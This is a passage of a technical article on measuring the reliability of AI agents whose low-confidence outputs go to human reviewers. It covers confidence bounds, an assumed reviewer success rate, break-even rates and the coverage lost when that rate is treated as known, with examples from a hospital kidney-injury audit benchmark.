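# Uncertainty in Human-Review Success Rates and AI Deployment Reliability Claims

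## How the reliability of an AI system with human review is measured

Organisations that use AI systems for professional work commonly accept some outputs automatically and send the rest to a human reviewer, who confirms or corrects them. The reliability of this arrangement is the probability that a case ends with a correct result, whether or not it was reviewed. That probability depends partly on the reviewer, so any claim about it needs a figure for how often human review succeeds. Organisations often assume this figure or estimate it from records collected separately from the test of the AI system. Uncertainty in the figure makes the reliability claim uncertain too.

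An accept-or-escalate policy decides which outputs a person reviews. In its simplest form, it lets outputs through without review if their confidence score is at or above a threshold (the accepted cases) and sends the rest to a person (the routed cases). Machine-learning researchers call the first half of this arrangement selective prediction, in which a classifier answers when it is confident enough and otherwise abstains. Work on selective prediction typically concerns errors among the answered cases, but a deployment's reliability also depends on the errors people make when they handle the abstentions.

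### An audit of patient records

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) is a benchmark of 750 retrospective audits from de-identified hospital records, with 30 patients for each of 25 scenarios. In one scenario, used here as a running example, the AI agent has to determine whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent, a language model with tools for searching the record, has to find the patient's baseline level of creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function), establish when the scan took place, and look for any later value at least 0.3 mg/dL above the baseline or at least 1.5 times as high. It then returns one of four verdicts: yes, no, indeterminate for lack of data, or indeterminate because the case is medically ambiguous. Either indeterminate verdict can be correct. For example, the creatinine thresholds do not apply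 to a patient on chronic dialysis, so the agent succeeds if it returns "medically ambiguous" for such a patient.

The agent also states its confidence as a percentage. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company Scale AI by largely the same team, used that percentage to decide which cases go to a human reviewer. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, a procedure for deciding whether an AI agent together with its human reviewers meets a stated level of reliability. With a threshold of 85%, for example, an audit with a stated confidence of 90% would stand as the agent wrote it, and an audit at 70% would go to a clinician. Because routing happens only after the agent has finished, changing the threshold affects who makes the final decision on a case but not the agent's work. Researchers can therefore run the agent once and replay the saved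 results under as many thresholds as they like.

### The reliability formula

Every case takes exactly one of the two routes, so the probability of a correct result splits into two parts:

P(correct) = P(accepted) × P(correct, given accepted) + P(routed) × P(correct, given routed).

Write c for the acceptance share, the fraction of cases that go through without review. Write a for the accepted-case success rate, the probability that an accepted output is correct, and a_h for the human-review success rate, the probability that a routed case ends with a correct result after review. Deployment reliability R is then

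R = c·a + (1 − c)·a_h.

R is a weighted average of a and a_h, so it always lies between them. The weight 1 − c is also the reviewers' workload, so the deployment's reliability and running cost both depend on c.

The value a is the share of unreviewed outputs that are correct, which can differ from the agent's overall accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the systems in the READY study, gave the correct verdict on 72.5% of the cases that the researchers used to choose thresholds. Among the outputs that it later passed through unreviewed, about 84% were correct, because the threshold had removed a disproportionate number of its failures. How many failures a threshold can remove depends on how well the system's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.4 had nearly the same accuracy as Sonnet 5, 72.8%, but its confidence separated them less well. A randomly chosen correct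 answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 68% for Sonnet 5. To meet the same reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its cases, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5.

The human-review success rate needs the same care because it describes the cases that the policy sends to review, which are the ones the agent was least sure of. Clinicians who handle ordinary audits well might do worse on these cases. As Chatrath and colleagues point out, the rate can also change with the threshold, since different thresholds send different cases to review. Treating the rate as a single constant, a_h, is a simplification, but it makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

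### Why the estimate alone is not enough

Suppose an organisation sets a reliability target Y, and the true R of its deployment is very slightly below Y. The organisation estimates R by testing the deployment on a sample of cases. Estimates vary from sample to sample and fall on both sides of the true R, so a rule that approves every deployment whose estimate exceeds Y would approve this inadequate one about half the time. A larger sample reduces the variation, but the odds stay about even for a deployment this close to the target.

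A lower confidence bound is a number computed from the data by a procedure whose result falls at or below the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%. It is one-sided because it guards only against overstating reliability, and a deployment that turns out more reliable than certified harms nobody. If the organisation approves a deployment only when the 95% lower bound reaches Y, it can approve one whose true reliability R is below Y only when the bound exceeds R, which happens in at most 5% of samples.

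The 95% describes how often the procedure would give a correct bound across repeated samples. If the computed bound is 0.80, the procedure does not give a 95% probability that R exceeds 0.80. The guarantee also does not apply to individual cases. In *ShiftGuard*, a study of when to trust an image classifier's answers, Gogulapati (2026) explains that the equivalent bound on errors concerns the error rate in a population and assumes that test cases and future cases are independent draws from that same population. Gogulapati also asks readers to distinguish the required rate, the confidence bound and the observed rate, because only the bound can be used to certify anything.

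For accepted cases the bound is simple to compute. Fix the threshold. Each accepted output is then correct with the same probability a, like the toss of a biased coin, and the number of correct outputs, given the number accepted, follows the binomial distribution. (The proof of a similar certificate in *SIFT* (2026), a method for checking whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful, begins with this step.) The standard bound for binomial data is the Clopper–Pearson bound. To find it, take a candidate value p for the success rate and ask how probable a result at least as good as the observed one would be if p were the truth. With k successes in n cases that probability is

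Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n.

It rises with p. The 95% lower bound is the value of p at which it equals 0.05. Any smaller success rate would make the observed result a stroke of luck rarer than one in twenty, and the procedure rules such rates out. (With no successes at all, the bound is zero.)

If 9 of 10 outputs are correct, the estimated success rate is 0.90. A true rate of 0.70 is still plausible, because it would produce nine or more successes 15% of the time. A true rate of 0.60 would do so only 4.6% of the time, which is below the 5% cutoff. The lower bound is 0.606, the rate at which this probability reaches 5%. With 90 correct outputs in 100, the estimate is the same but the lower bound is 0.836. Sample size can therefore account for most of the difference between a weak certificate and a strong one. In Gogulapati's experiment, two of the five confidence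 scores could not be used to certify an error rate of 5% at any threshold when only 250 labelled images were available.

The crossing point equals the 0.05 quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, which any statistics package can compute. Statisticians call the bound exact because it comes from the binomial distribution itself rather than a normal approximation, as *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026), a paper on auditing privacy guarantees, explains. The bound is still cautious, because its coverage, the probability that it falls on the correct side of the true value, is at least 95% but can be higher since counts are whole numbers. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) states this minimum-coverage guarantee for the upper version of the bound.

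### The READY procedure

All of this assumes that the threshold was fixed before anyone looked at the test outcomes. If an analyst tries thirty thresholds on one set of cases and keeps the best, the choice partly reflects luck, and an ordinary 95% bound for that threshold no longer has 95% coverage. One usual remedy is to divide the allowed error among all the candidates. Gogulapati examined 315 candidate rules and gave each an error allowance of 0.05/315, or about 0.00016. By the union bound (the chance of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the individual chances), all 315 bounds held together with 95% confidence. The other usual remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it on another.

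READY takes the second approach. The researchers divide the cases into a development set and a held-out qualification set. On the development set, they look for the threshold that meets the reliability requirement at the lowest cost. If every review costs the same, this is the threshold that requires the fewest reviews. They freeze the policy before examining outcomes in the qualification set, then use those outcomes to compute the lower confidence bound on R. The policy qualifies only if the bound reaches Y. If it falls short, they must test any revised policy on a new held-out set.

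Splitting the cases this way leaves half of them out of the final bound, but there is some evidence of its benefit. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran six document-heavy financial services workflows through four language models and compared review thresholds picked with hindsight against thresholds set on half the cases and applied to the other half. For tools that had to cite sources and state a confidence, the hindsight thresholds implied reviewing 40% of the output and the split-sample thresholds 49%. Even with the split-sample thresholds, the remaining errors exceeded a 1% tolerance in 3 of 20 configurations. Ahuja's headline discrepancy is larger, a factor of 2.7, but that ratio matches the plain tools, which stated no confidence, so reviewers had to check everything.

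In their own study, Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 AI systems on all 750 hospital audits, for 12,000 runs. They randomly split the cases into 375 for development and 375 for qualification, using the same split for every system. No clinician reviewed all the routed cases, so the researchers set a_h to a declared value of 0.90. They also added a margin of 0.05 at the development stage, so a threshold had to reach an estimated reliability of 0.81 on the development cases before it could qualify at a target of 0.76. The margin allows for chance in selecting the threshold and for the gap between an estimate and its lower bound. Over a range of targets, 95% of the frozen policies qualified with the margin, and 46% would have qualified without it.

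At the 0.76 target, 15 of the 16 systems qualified. GLM-5.2 did not, because its lower bound was 0.725. Its estimate was 0.762, so a rule based on estimates would have passed it. Its policy sent only 10.9% of cases to review, the lowest share in the study. The researchers calculate that a margin of 0.075 would have been enough for GLM-5.2 to qualify, but 32% of cases would then have gone to review. They know this only from the qualification results, so under their own rule a policy built with that margin would have to be tested on new cases.

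### Claude Sonnet 5 at a target of 0.76

Sonnet 5 passed more comfortably, with a published review share of 29.6%, an estimated reliability of 0.856 and a 95% lower bound of 0.826 for its frozen policy. The preprint gives only rounded rates, but the underlying counts can be calculated from them. A review share of 29.6% means that 111 of the 375 cases were routed to review and 264 were accepted. With a_h at 0.90, the routed cases contribute 99.9 expected successes. Of the accepted outputs, 221 must have been correct for the estimate to round to 0.856, since 220 would give 0.853 and 222 would give 0.858.

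| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification cases | 375 | published |
| Routed to review | 111 | 29.6% of 375 |
| Accepted | 264 | 375 − 111 |
| Correct among accepted | about 221 | reconstructed from the rounded estimate |
| Accepted-case success rate, estimate | 0.837 | 221 / 264 |
| Accepted-case success rate, 95% lower bound | about 0.795 | Clopper–Pearson, 221 of 264 |
| Human-review success rate | 0.90 | declared |
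| Deployment reliability, estimate | 0.856 | published |
| Deployment reliability, 95% lower bound | 0.826 | published |

The estimate is 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 0.856. Replacing only the accepted-case rate with its Clopper–Pearson lower bound gives a lower bound of 0.704 × 0.795 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 0.826 for the estimate. This agrees with the published figure, which is good reason to trust the reconstructed counts. The policy qualifies because 0.826 exceeds 0.76.

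In their description of the method, Chatrath and colleagues call for a bound on the average of case-level values (1 or 0 for an accepted case, 0.90 for a routed one), which would account for variation in the acceptance share between samples of patients. The worked computation in their appendix instead treats the observed share as the true one. This makes little difference for Sonnet 5. A share measured on 375 cases has a standard error of about 0.024, and because a and a_h differ by only about 0.06, an error of that size changes R by roughly 0.0015. The effect would be larger if the gap between agent and reviewer were wider.

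In the 0.826 figure, "correct" means agreeing with the benchmark's reference verdicts, most of which came from AI models. Chatrath and colleagues gave three AI models the full scoring criteria and had them judge every case. All three agreed on 556 cases, a majority decided another 183, and clinicians decided the remaining 11. A subset was also checked separately against the judgments of a board of clinicians. Two of the three AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are also among the 16 systems tested.

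The mix of cases also comes from the benchmark. The READY preprint describes it as the natural distribution of the cohort, but the benchmark's developers balanced their sampling across provisional yes, no and indeterminate groups and warn against reading the result as clinical prevalence. A hospital with more of the hard cases would have a different R. The binomial calculation also treats the 264 accepted audits as independent, although they come from only 25 scenarios. If an agent that misreads one kidney-injury audit tends to misread the others, the sample contains less information than 264 independent audits would, and the true bound is lower. Chatrath and colleagues require an analysis by cluster where cases share a patient, a site or another higher-level unit, but their worked bound uses single cases.

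### Where the human-review success rate comes from

The best way to estimate a_h is to observe reviewers on the routed cases themselves. Reviewers work through every case that the frozen policy sends them in the qualification set, and evaluators score each final result. Each of the 375 cases then ends as a success or a failure, so the total number of successes can be treated as a single binomial count, and one Clopper–Pearson bound covers R directly. Suppose clinicians had reviewed Sonnet 5's 111 routed cases and resolved 100 of them correctly. The deployment would have 321 successes in 375, which gives the same estimate as before, 0.856, and a lower bound of about 0.823. That bound is only 0.003 below the published one and would not depend on any assumption about clinicians. It would also avoid the problem with the acceptance share, which no longer enters the calculation.

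However, observing review outcomes directly takes a lot of work. A saved agent run can be reused for any threshold, but a review outcome exists only for a case that somebody has reviewed, and 111 chart reviews for one system at one target add up quickly over 16 systems and a range of targets. An organisation may prefer to estimate a_h from separate records of how its reviewers did on other cases. This estimate has its own sampling error, which the calculation behind the 0.826 does not include. Chatrath and colleagues note that this uncertainty has to carry through to the result, and that a conservative qualification would replace the estimate with a lower confidence bound on a_h. The other cases may also differ from the ones that the policy routes.

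The remaining option is to assume a value for a_h. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Murić and Minton, 2026) studies a policy that sends cases with scores between two thresholds to a human reviewer. It assumes the reviewer is perfect, which in the notation used here means a_h = 1. This assumption keeps the mathematics tractable when finding the most efficient thresholds for a given review budget, but a reliability claim that relied on it would count every case sent to review as a success.

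The READY study also assumes a success rate for human review, though a less generous one of 0.90, and reports the lowest success rate at which each policy would still qualify. Because the 0.90 is assumed rather than measured, it has no statistical confidence attached to it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's policy at the 0.76 target sent all 375 cases to review, so its estimate and lower bound were both exactly 0.900, and neither used observed outcomes. For Sonnet 5, the assumption covers 29.6% of the cases. Its policy qualifies at 0.76, with 95% confidence in the accepted cases, provided that clinicians reach a correct result in 90% of the cases sent to them.

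## Human-review success as a declared assumption

Sonnet 5's qualification at 0.76 is conditional on the declared a_h of 0.90. The 95% bound's 5% chance of error covers only the possibility that the accepted cases in the sample made the agent look better than it is, not the possibility that 0.90 is wrong.

If the assumption is false, the 5% limit no longer applies. Suppose Sonnet 5's accepted outputs are correct 80% of the time, and clinicians succeed on only 60% of the cases it routes to them. With the same split of 264 accepted and 111 routed cases, deployment reliability is 0.704 × 0.80 + 0.296 × 0.60 = 0.741, which is below the target. An analyst who entered 0.90 for a_h would still approve this policy in about 98% of samples. The binomial calculation would be correct every time, and testing the agent on more cases would only make the wrong approval more likely.

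### The break-even review rate

One way to see how much a claim depends on the declared value is to keep the policy fixed and lower a_h until the bound on R falls to the target. The value at that point is the break-even review rate, the lowest human-review success rate at which the frozen policy still qualifies. Write a_L for the 95% lower bound on the accepted-case success rate. The policy qualifies when

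c·a_L + (1 − c)·a_h ≥ Y,

so the break-even rate is

(Y − c·a_L) / (1 − c).

For Sonnet 5, c is 0.704 and a_L is about 0.795, which gives (0.76 − 0.5597) / 0.296 = 0.677, matching the published figure. Clinicians would have to resolve about 75 of the 111 routed cases correctly on average, while the 0.90 assumption implies that they would resolve 100.

The claim can therefore use a much weaker condition. Sonnet 5's policy meets the target, with 95% confidence, if clinicians succeed on at least 67.7% of the cases it routes. Weakening the condition does not lower the confidence level, because with the routed share fixed, only a_L is subject to sampling error. Whenever a_L is at or below the true a, the conditional claim holds for every value of a_h at once. A hospital that would rather assume a_h = 0.80 can use that value and get a lower bound of about 0.797 for the same policy, still at 95%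 confidence.

The break-even rates in the READY study vary widely, although every policy below except GLM-5.2's received the verdict "qualified" at 0.76.

| System | Share of cases reviewed | 95% lower bound, a_h = 0.90 | Break-even review rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.3% | 0.811 | 0.661 |
| Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 0.826 | 0.677 |
| Opus 5 | 22.4% | 0.807 | 0.690 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0.900 | 0.760 |
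| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 67.7% | 0.837 | 0.786 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 0.797 | 0.805 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 33.9% | 0.777 | 0.851 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 0.764 | 0.890 |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 0.725 | none |

The assumed human-review success rate, a_h, can fall below 0.90 by at most the bound's surplus over the target divided by the share of cases reviewed. GPT-5.5 has a surplus of 0.051 and sends 21.3% of cases to review, so a_h can fall by 0.24. Kimi-K2.7-Code has a larger surplus, 0.077, but sends 67.7% of cases to review, so a_h can fall by only 0.11. GPT-5.6-Luna has a surplus of 0.004, and its bound would fall below the target if clinicians were right 88% of the time.

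The same arithmetic shows why better reviewers cannot bring GLM-5.2 up to the target. Its bound is 0.035 too low, and it sends only 10.9% of cases to review, so a_h would have to rise by 0.32, to 1.22, which is above the maximum possible rate of 1. Even with perfect reviewers, the bound would be about 0.736. Most of this deployment's reliability comes from outputs that nobody reviews, so reaching the target would require better accepted outputs or a different threshold.

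*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses "break-even" for a different comparison. Review makes a system more accurate only if reviewers are right more often than the model on the same escalated cases. In the paper's test, a classifier predicted whether the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon, and it was 93.05% accurate on the days the policy escalated. Simulated reviewers with 90% accuracy lowered the system's overall accuracy from 0.927 to 0.913, while reviewers with 95% accuracy raised it to 0.936.

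Sonnet 5 is much less accurate on the cases it routes to clinicians than on the accepted cases. The published results by verdict imply that it answered 282 of its 375 qualification cases correctly. About 221 of those correct answers were in the accepted group, which leaves about 61 among the 111 routed cases, or 55%. Clinicians would therefore improve on the agent at any success rate above about 0.55, but the deployment qualifies only if they reach 0.677.

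### How plausible 0.90 is

The READY preprint explains why it had to assume a review rate but offers no data to support 0.90. The closest evidence comes from the benchmark paper, for which Chatrath and colleagues asked clinicians to check a sample of the reference verdicts. The clinicians agreed with the reference in 64 of 70 cases (91%), including all 46 on which the three AI judges had been unanimous and 18 of the 24 (75%) on which the judges had split two to one. In a separate set of 25 cases, each checked by two clinicians, the two agreed with each other 80% of the time.

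The 91% is close to 0.90, but it comes from a check of the reference verdicts, in which clinicians read three AI-written reports and did not search the patient record themselves. It does not measure how often a reviewer corrects a wrong output. The lower figure may be more relevant, since the cases an agent is least sure of probably resemble the ones that divided the judges. If clinicians succeeded on 75% of routed cases, only 5 of the 15 qualifying policies would still qualify.

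There are also general reasons to doubt a high value. In their READY preprint, Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. They describe overreliance on the AI as a central failure mode of human review. A clinician who receives a finished audit with a confident argument may simply agree with it.

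### Changing the assumption changes the policy

The READY procedure uses the declared value, a_h, twice: on the development cases to choose a threshold, and on the qualification cases to compute the bound. To test how much a_h matters, the researchers repeated the whole procedure with five values of it. Each value was tested on 31 targets for each of the 16 systems, or 496 policies.

| Assumed a_h | Mean share of cases reviewed | Policies qualifying, of 496 | Highest target reached by a policy that accepts any cases |
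|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 76.3% | 318 | 0.775 |
| 0.85 | 65.1% | 472 | 0.805 |
| 0.90 | 53.0% | 469 | at least 0.850 |
| 0.95 | 44.6% | 467 | at least 0.850 |
| 1.00 | 38.9% | 463 | at least 0.850 |

(The sweep stops at a target of 0.85, so the last three entries in the final column are minimums.)

Lowering a_h from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the mean review share by 23 percentage points. At 0.80, 311 of the 496 policies send every case to a person. The bottom row shows results for the perfect reviewer that Murić and Minton assume, which makes the agents appear to need considerably less human review. The declared value therefore affects projected workload as well as projected reliability.

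The number of qualifying policies jumps when the assumed human-review success rate, a_h, rises from 0.80 to 0.85, then falls slightly with each further increase. The jump comes largely from policies that review every case. Their bound is exactly a_h, so at 0.80 they fail every target above 0.80, and at 0.85 or higher they pass every target in the sweep. From 0.85 upwards, only policies that accept some cases can fail, and the number that fail rises from 24 to 27, 29 and then 33.

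This could not happen with a frozen policy, because its bound never falls as a_h rises. In the sweep, however, the researchers select a new threshold for each value. A higher a_h makes the development requirement easier to meet, so the cheapest adequate threshold may accept more cases. The agent was less confident in these additional cases, and they can lower the accepted-case bound by more than the generous assumption adds.

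GPT-5.6-Luna shows this at the 0.76 target, where it qualifies at a_h = 0.80, fails at 0.85 and qualifies again at 0.90. At both 0.85 and 0.90, its policy sends 41.6% of cases to review and has the break-even rate of 0.890 given above, so it passes at 0.90 but fails at 0.85, where its bound is about 0.743. At a_h = 0.80, the development requirement forces a stricter threshold that sends 56.0% of cases to review. In the study's results for the 0.80 target, the same threshold has a bound of 0.828 when a_h is 0.90. Lowering a_h to 0.80 reduces that bound by 0.056 to 0.772, which still meets the 0.76 target.

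The stricter policy's break-even human-review success rate at the 0.76 target is about 0.78. With 54 more reviews in 375 cases, this policy would have let GPT-5.6-Luna meet the target with considerably worse reviewers than the weaker policy allows. The selection rule did not choose it at assumed success rates of 0.85 or 0.90 because the rule selects the policy with the least review that meets the development requirement, and the weaker policy met it at both rates.

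GLM-5.2 is a more extreme case, since it qualifies at 0.76 only under the most pessimistic of the five assumptions, a_h = 0.80. At that value its policy sends 37.6% of cases to human review, compared with 10.9% at the other four. An organisation could choose its threshold with a deliberately low a_h, which would work much like a larger safety margin, but it would have to commit to that value before seeing any qualification results.

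### When every case goes to review

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the limiting case because its policy accepts nothing without review. Its confidence scores took only five distinct values across the benchmark, which left few possible thresholds. At the 0.76 target, no threshold that accepted any cases met the development requirement.

With c at zero, the reliability formula reduces to R = a_h, so the estimate and the lower bound both equal the declared 0.90. The break-even rate equals the target, 0.76, and the policy qualifies because 0.90 is higher. None of these figures would change if all 375 of Gemini's verdicts were wrong and its stated confidence stayed the same. Chatrath and colleagues mark the result as not a deployment and advise comparing systems by how much review they need.

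The interval has no width because the gap between the estimate and the bound is c multiplied by the gap for accepted cases alone. As review increases, c shrinks and the interval narrows. The gap between the estimate and the bound is 0.037 for GLM-5.2, 0.030 for Sonnet 5, 0.023 for Kimi-K2.7-Code and zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The interval can therefore be narrow because an assumption has replaced data, whereas a narrow interval normally indicates plenty of data. At a target of 0.80, DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepts only 58 cases, and its deployment estimate is 0.015 above its lower bound, although the corresponding gap for those 58 cases alone is about 0.10. Ranking the systems by lower bound at the 0.76 target would put Gemini 3.1 Pro first, even though its score is based on no measured successes.

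Chatrath and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stricter definition of success, counting an agent's correct verdict as a failure if the investigation included a prohibited shortcut, such as inferring a diagnosis from an administrative code alone. The agents' success rates fell by between 4.5 and 13.1 percentage points, while a_h stayed at 0.90. All 16 systems qualified at 0.76, one more than before, because the policies sent more cases to human review under the stricter standard. All three Gemini systems now sent every case to review and scored exactly 0.900. Keeping a_h at 0.90 assumes that clinicians meet the stricter standard as often as they met the easier one.

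More review could also raise R towards the declared value of 0.90 but never past it, because accepted outputs were correct less than 90% of the time at every observed threshold. A hospital that needed 0.95 would find every agent in the study inadequate because of a review success rate that was assumed rather than measured.

### Conditional and unconditional readings

The reason to declare a value is that evaluations otherwise often assume one without saying so. Yu and colleagues observe that many evaluations of deferral to humans assume a perfect reviewer. The READY preprint states its assumption in the set-up, repeats it with the main results and publishes a break-even rate for each qualifying policy. It also keeps declared values separate from the case records, so an organisation with its own figure for a_h can recompute the result without running the agent again.

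However, summaries of the result can easily omit this condition. The preprint's abstract compares how much human review Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 need to qualify at 76%, without mentioning the assumed human-review success rate of 0.90. *Introducing READY*, Scale AI's announcement of the project by Xue, Chatrath and Zhu, makes the same comparison without the condition. It mentions the assumed 90% two findings later, in connection with the reliability ceiling, and says elsewhere that READY certifies results "under the stated assumptions". A reader who stops at the first finding would not learn that the comparison depends on an assumed figure.

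The difference in how much human review the two systems need depends heavily on a_h, the assumed success rate of that review. At a_h = 0.80, Sonnet 5 needs 41.6% review and the other system needs 68.8%, a difference of 27.2 percentage points. At a_h = 1.00, they need 25.6% and 27.2%, a difference of only 1.6 points. Sonnet 5 needs less review at all five values of a_h, so the ranking does not change across them, but the published gap of 9.6 points applies to only one assumption about clinicians' success rate.

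The objection is therefore a good one against headline figures but much weaker against the break-even rate, because reporting that rate makes the condition part of the claim. "Qualifies at 0.76 if clinicians succeed on at least 67.7% of the cases it routes" is harder to misread than "qualifies at 0.76", and the hospital can check whether its clinicians reach that rate. Yu and colleagues likewise conclude that reviewer accuracy should be estimated from audited decisions.

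The check could be small for Sonnet 5. If clinicians reviewed a random 20 of the cases that its policy routes to them and resolved 18 correctly, the 95% lower bound on a_h would be 0.717, which is above the break-even rate. The hospital would still have to allow for the chance that either this bound or the one on accepted cases is wrong. For GPT-5.6-Luna, clinicians who also resolved 90% correctly would have to review more than 2,000 routed cases before the lower bound on a_h rose above 0.890.

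## The error from treating an estimated review rate as known

A hospital that has checked its clinicians' work can estimate its human-review success rate instead of assuming one. Suppose it has records of 20 separate reviews, 18 of which ended with a correct result. The observed rate is 0.90, the same rate the READY study declared. If the hospital uses it as a plug-in estimate, entering it into the formula as if it were known exactly, Sonnet 5's estimated reliability is still 0.856, the lower bound is still 0.826, and the policy still qualifies at 0.76.

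However, the 0.90 now comes from 20 cases, and another 20 could easily have given a different figure. Clinicians with a true success rate of 0.80 would resolve 18 or more cases out of 20 about 21% of the time. If 0.80 were the true rate, and Sonnet 5's accepted outputs were correct as often as they were in the sample, the deployment's reliability would be 0.826, which is no higher than the supposed lower bound. The error in a_h alone would account for the whole gap of 0.030 between the estimate and the bound, leaving no room for the sampling error in the accepted cases that the gap was meant to cover.

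A single review can decide whether GPT-5.6-Luna's policy passes. Its break-even rate is 0.890, so the policy passes with 18 successes in 20 reviews (an observed rate of 0.90) but fails with 17 (0.85).

### The variance of estimated reliability

Write â and â_h for the estimated success rates on accepted cases and in human review. With the acceptance share c fixed, the estimated deployment reliability is

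R̂ = c·â + (1 − c)·â_h.

Subtracting the true R from both sides shows how the two errors combine:

R̂ − R = c·(â − a) + (1 − c)·(â_h − a_h).

The variance is the average squared error over repeated samples. Squaring the right-hand side gives one term for each error and a third term for their covariance. If the accepted cases and the separate reviews are independent samples, the covariance is zero, which leaves

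Var(R̂) ≈ c²σ_a² + (1 − c)²σ_h².

Here σ_a and σ_h are the standard errors of the two estimated rates. For n accepted cases and m separate reviews, the binomial distribution gives σ_a² = a(1 − a)/n and σ_h² = a_h(1 − a_h)/m. The covariance could be non-zero if some patients appear in both sets.

For Sonnet 5, 221 correct outputs among 264 accepted cases give σ_a = 0.0227. Multiplied by c = 0.704, this contributes 0.0160 to the error in R̂. The 20 reviews give σ_h = 0.0671, which contributes 0.0199 when multiplied by 0.296. Variances add, so the standard error of R̂ is √(0.0160² + 0.0199²) = 0.0255. Because there are only 20 reviews, they account for about 61% of the variance, even though the policy sends only 29.6% of cases to review.

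### How often the plug-in bound is correct

The plug-in bound allows only for the first term. In its approximate form, which treats the errors as normally distributed, it is

L = R̂ − 1.645·cσ_a.

The multiplier 1.645 is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 95% of the time. L is a correct lower bound when L ≤ R, which is the same as R̂ − R ≤ 1.645·cσ_a. But R̂ − R has the larger standard error √(c²σ_a² + (1 − c)²σ_h²). Dividing both sides by it gives the probability that the bound is correct:

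coverage ≈ Φ(1.645·cσ_a / √(c²σ_a² + (1 − c)²σ_h²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the true review rate really were known, σ_h would be zero and the coverage would be Φ(1.645), or 95%. Any error in the review rate makes the fraction smaller and lowers the coverage.

The table applies the formula to the Sonnet 5 counts, taking 0.837 and 0.90 as the true success rates. These are illustrative calculations, not published results.

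| Separate reviews | Review contribution to error in R̂ | Standard error of R̂ | Coverage of a nominal 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0199 | 0.0255 | 85% |
| 50 | 0.0126 | 0.0203 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.0089 | 0.0183 | 92.5% |
| 500 | 0.0040 | 0.0165 | 94.5% |

With 20 reviews, the bound is too high in about 15% of samples, rather than the stated 5%. An organisation would therefore approve a deployment that fell just short of its target about 15% of the time.

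The normal approximation makes the plug-in bound look slightly worse than it is. The READY study uses the more cautious Clopper–Pearson bound for accepted cases, which by itself would have coverage of about 96% here. Combining that bound with binomial probabilities for the 20 reviews gives coverage of about 88%, still well short of 95%.

Most of the failures come from lucky sets of reviews. Clinicians with a true success rate of 0.90 would resolve all 20 cases correctly about 12% of the time. The hospital would then enter 1.00 for a_h. With Sonnet 5's accepted cases unchanged, the hospital's "lower bound" would be 0.856, which equals the true reliability in this example and leaves no safety margin.

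### More review makes the error worse

When a policy sends more cases to people, R depends less on the accepted cases and more on the estimated review rate. The next table repeats the calculation for other policies in the READY study, using accepted-case counts reconstructed from the published rates. It again treats the observed accepted-case rates as true and sets a_h at 0.90. The DeepSeek-V4-Flash policy is for a target of 0.80, and the rest are for 0.76.

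| System | Share of cases reviewed | Coverage with 20 reviews | Coverage with 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 94% | 95% |
| Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 85% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 81% | 91% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 67.7% | 67% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84.5% | 58% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 50% | 50% |

At full review, c is zero and the plug-in interval has zero width, as it did with a declared value, so the "lower bound" is the observed review success rate. An estimate is about as likely to be above the true value as below it, so the coverage is Φ(0), or 50%. With a small sample, the exact figure depends on whole-number counts. If the true rate is 0.90, 18 or fewer successes in 20 give a correct bound, which happens 61% of the time because a result of exactly 18 counts as correct. Collecting more reviews brings the estimate closer to the true rate, but the estimate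 will still be too high about half the time.

### A larger AI test makes the bound less trustworthy

A hospital that wants a stronger certificate might run the agent on more cases, since runs are cheaper than clinicians' time. This reduces σ_a and raises the plug-in bound but leaves σ_h unchanged. If the hospital keeps the same 20 reviews and tests Sonnet 5 on 1,500 cases instead of 375, the contribution of the accepted cases halves to 0.0080. The approximate plug-in bound rises from 0.829 to 0.843, while its coverage falls from 85% to 73%. With 3,750 cases, the bound is 0.847 and the coverage is 66%.

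With 1,500 cases, the extra testing lowers the estimate's standard error from 0.0255 to 0.0214. But the allowance the hospital subtracts falls by half, much more than the actual error does. As the AI test grows without limit, the allowance approaches zero and the coverage again approaches 50%.

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulations of language-model rankings. A standard ranking model that treated all judges as equally reliable gave confidence intervals with too little coverage, and coverage fell further as the number of comparisons grew. The intervals narrowed, but the bias from ignoring differences between judges remained. More comparisons could not remove that bias, whereas more reviews would reduce the error in a_h. But the error in a_h stays similarly fixed while the hospital keeps using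 the same 20 reviews.

### The same mistake in other fields

Epidemiologists face a closely related problem when estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They correct the share of positive results using the test's sensitivity (how often it detects the disease) and specificity (how often it clears a healthy person). Both numbers usually come from separate validation studies. In *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) simulated 1,000 combinations of true rates and sample sizes, with about 1,000 datasets for each and validation studies of 50 to 5,000 people.

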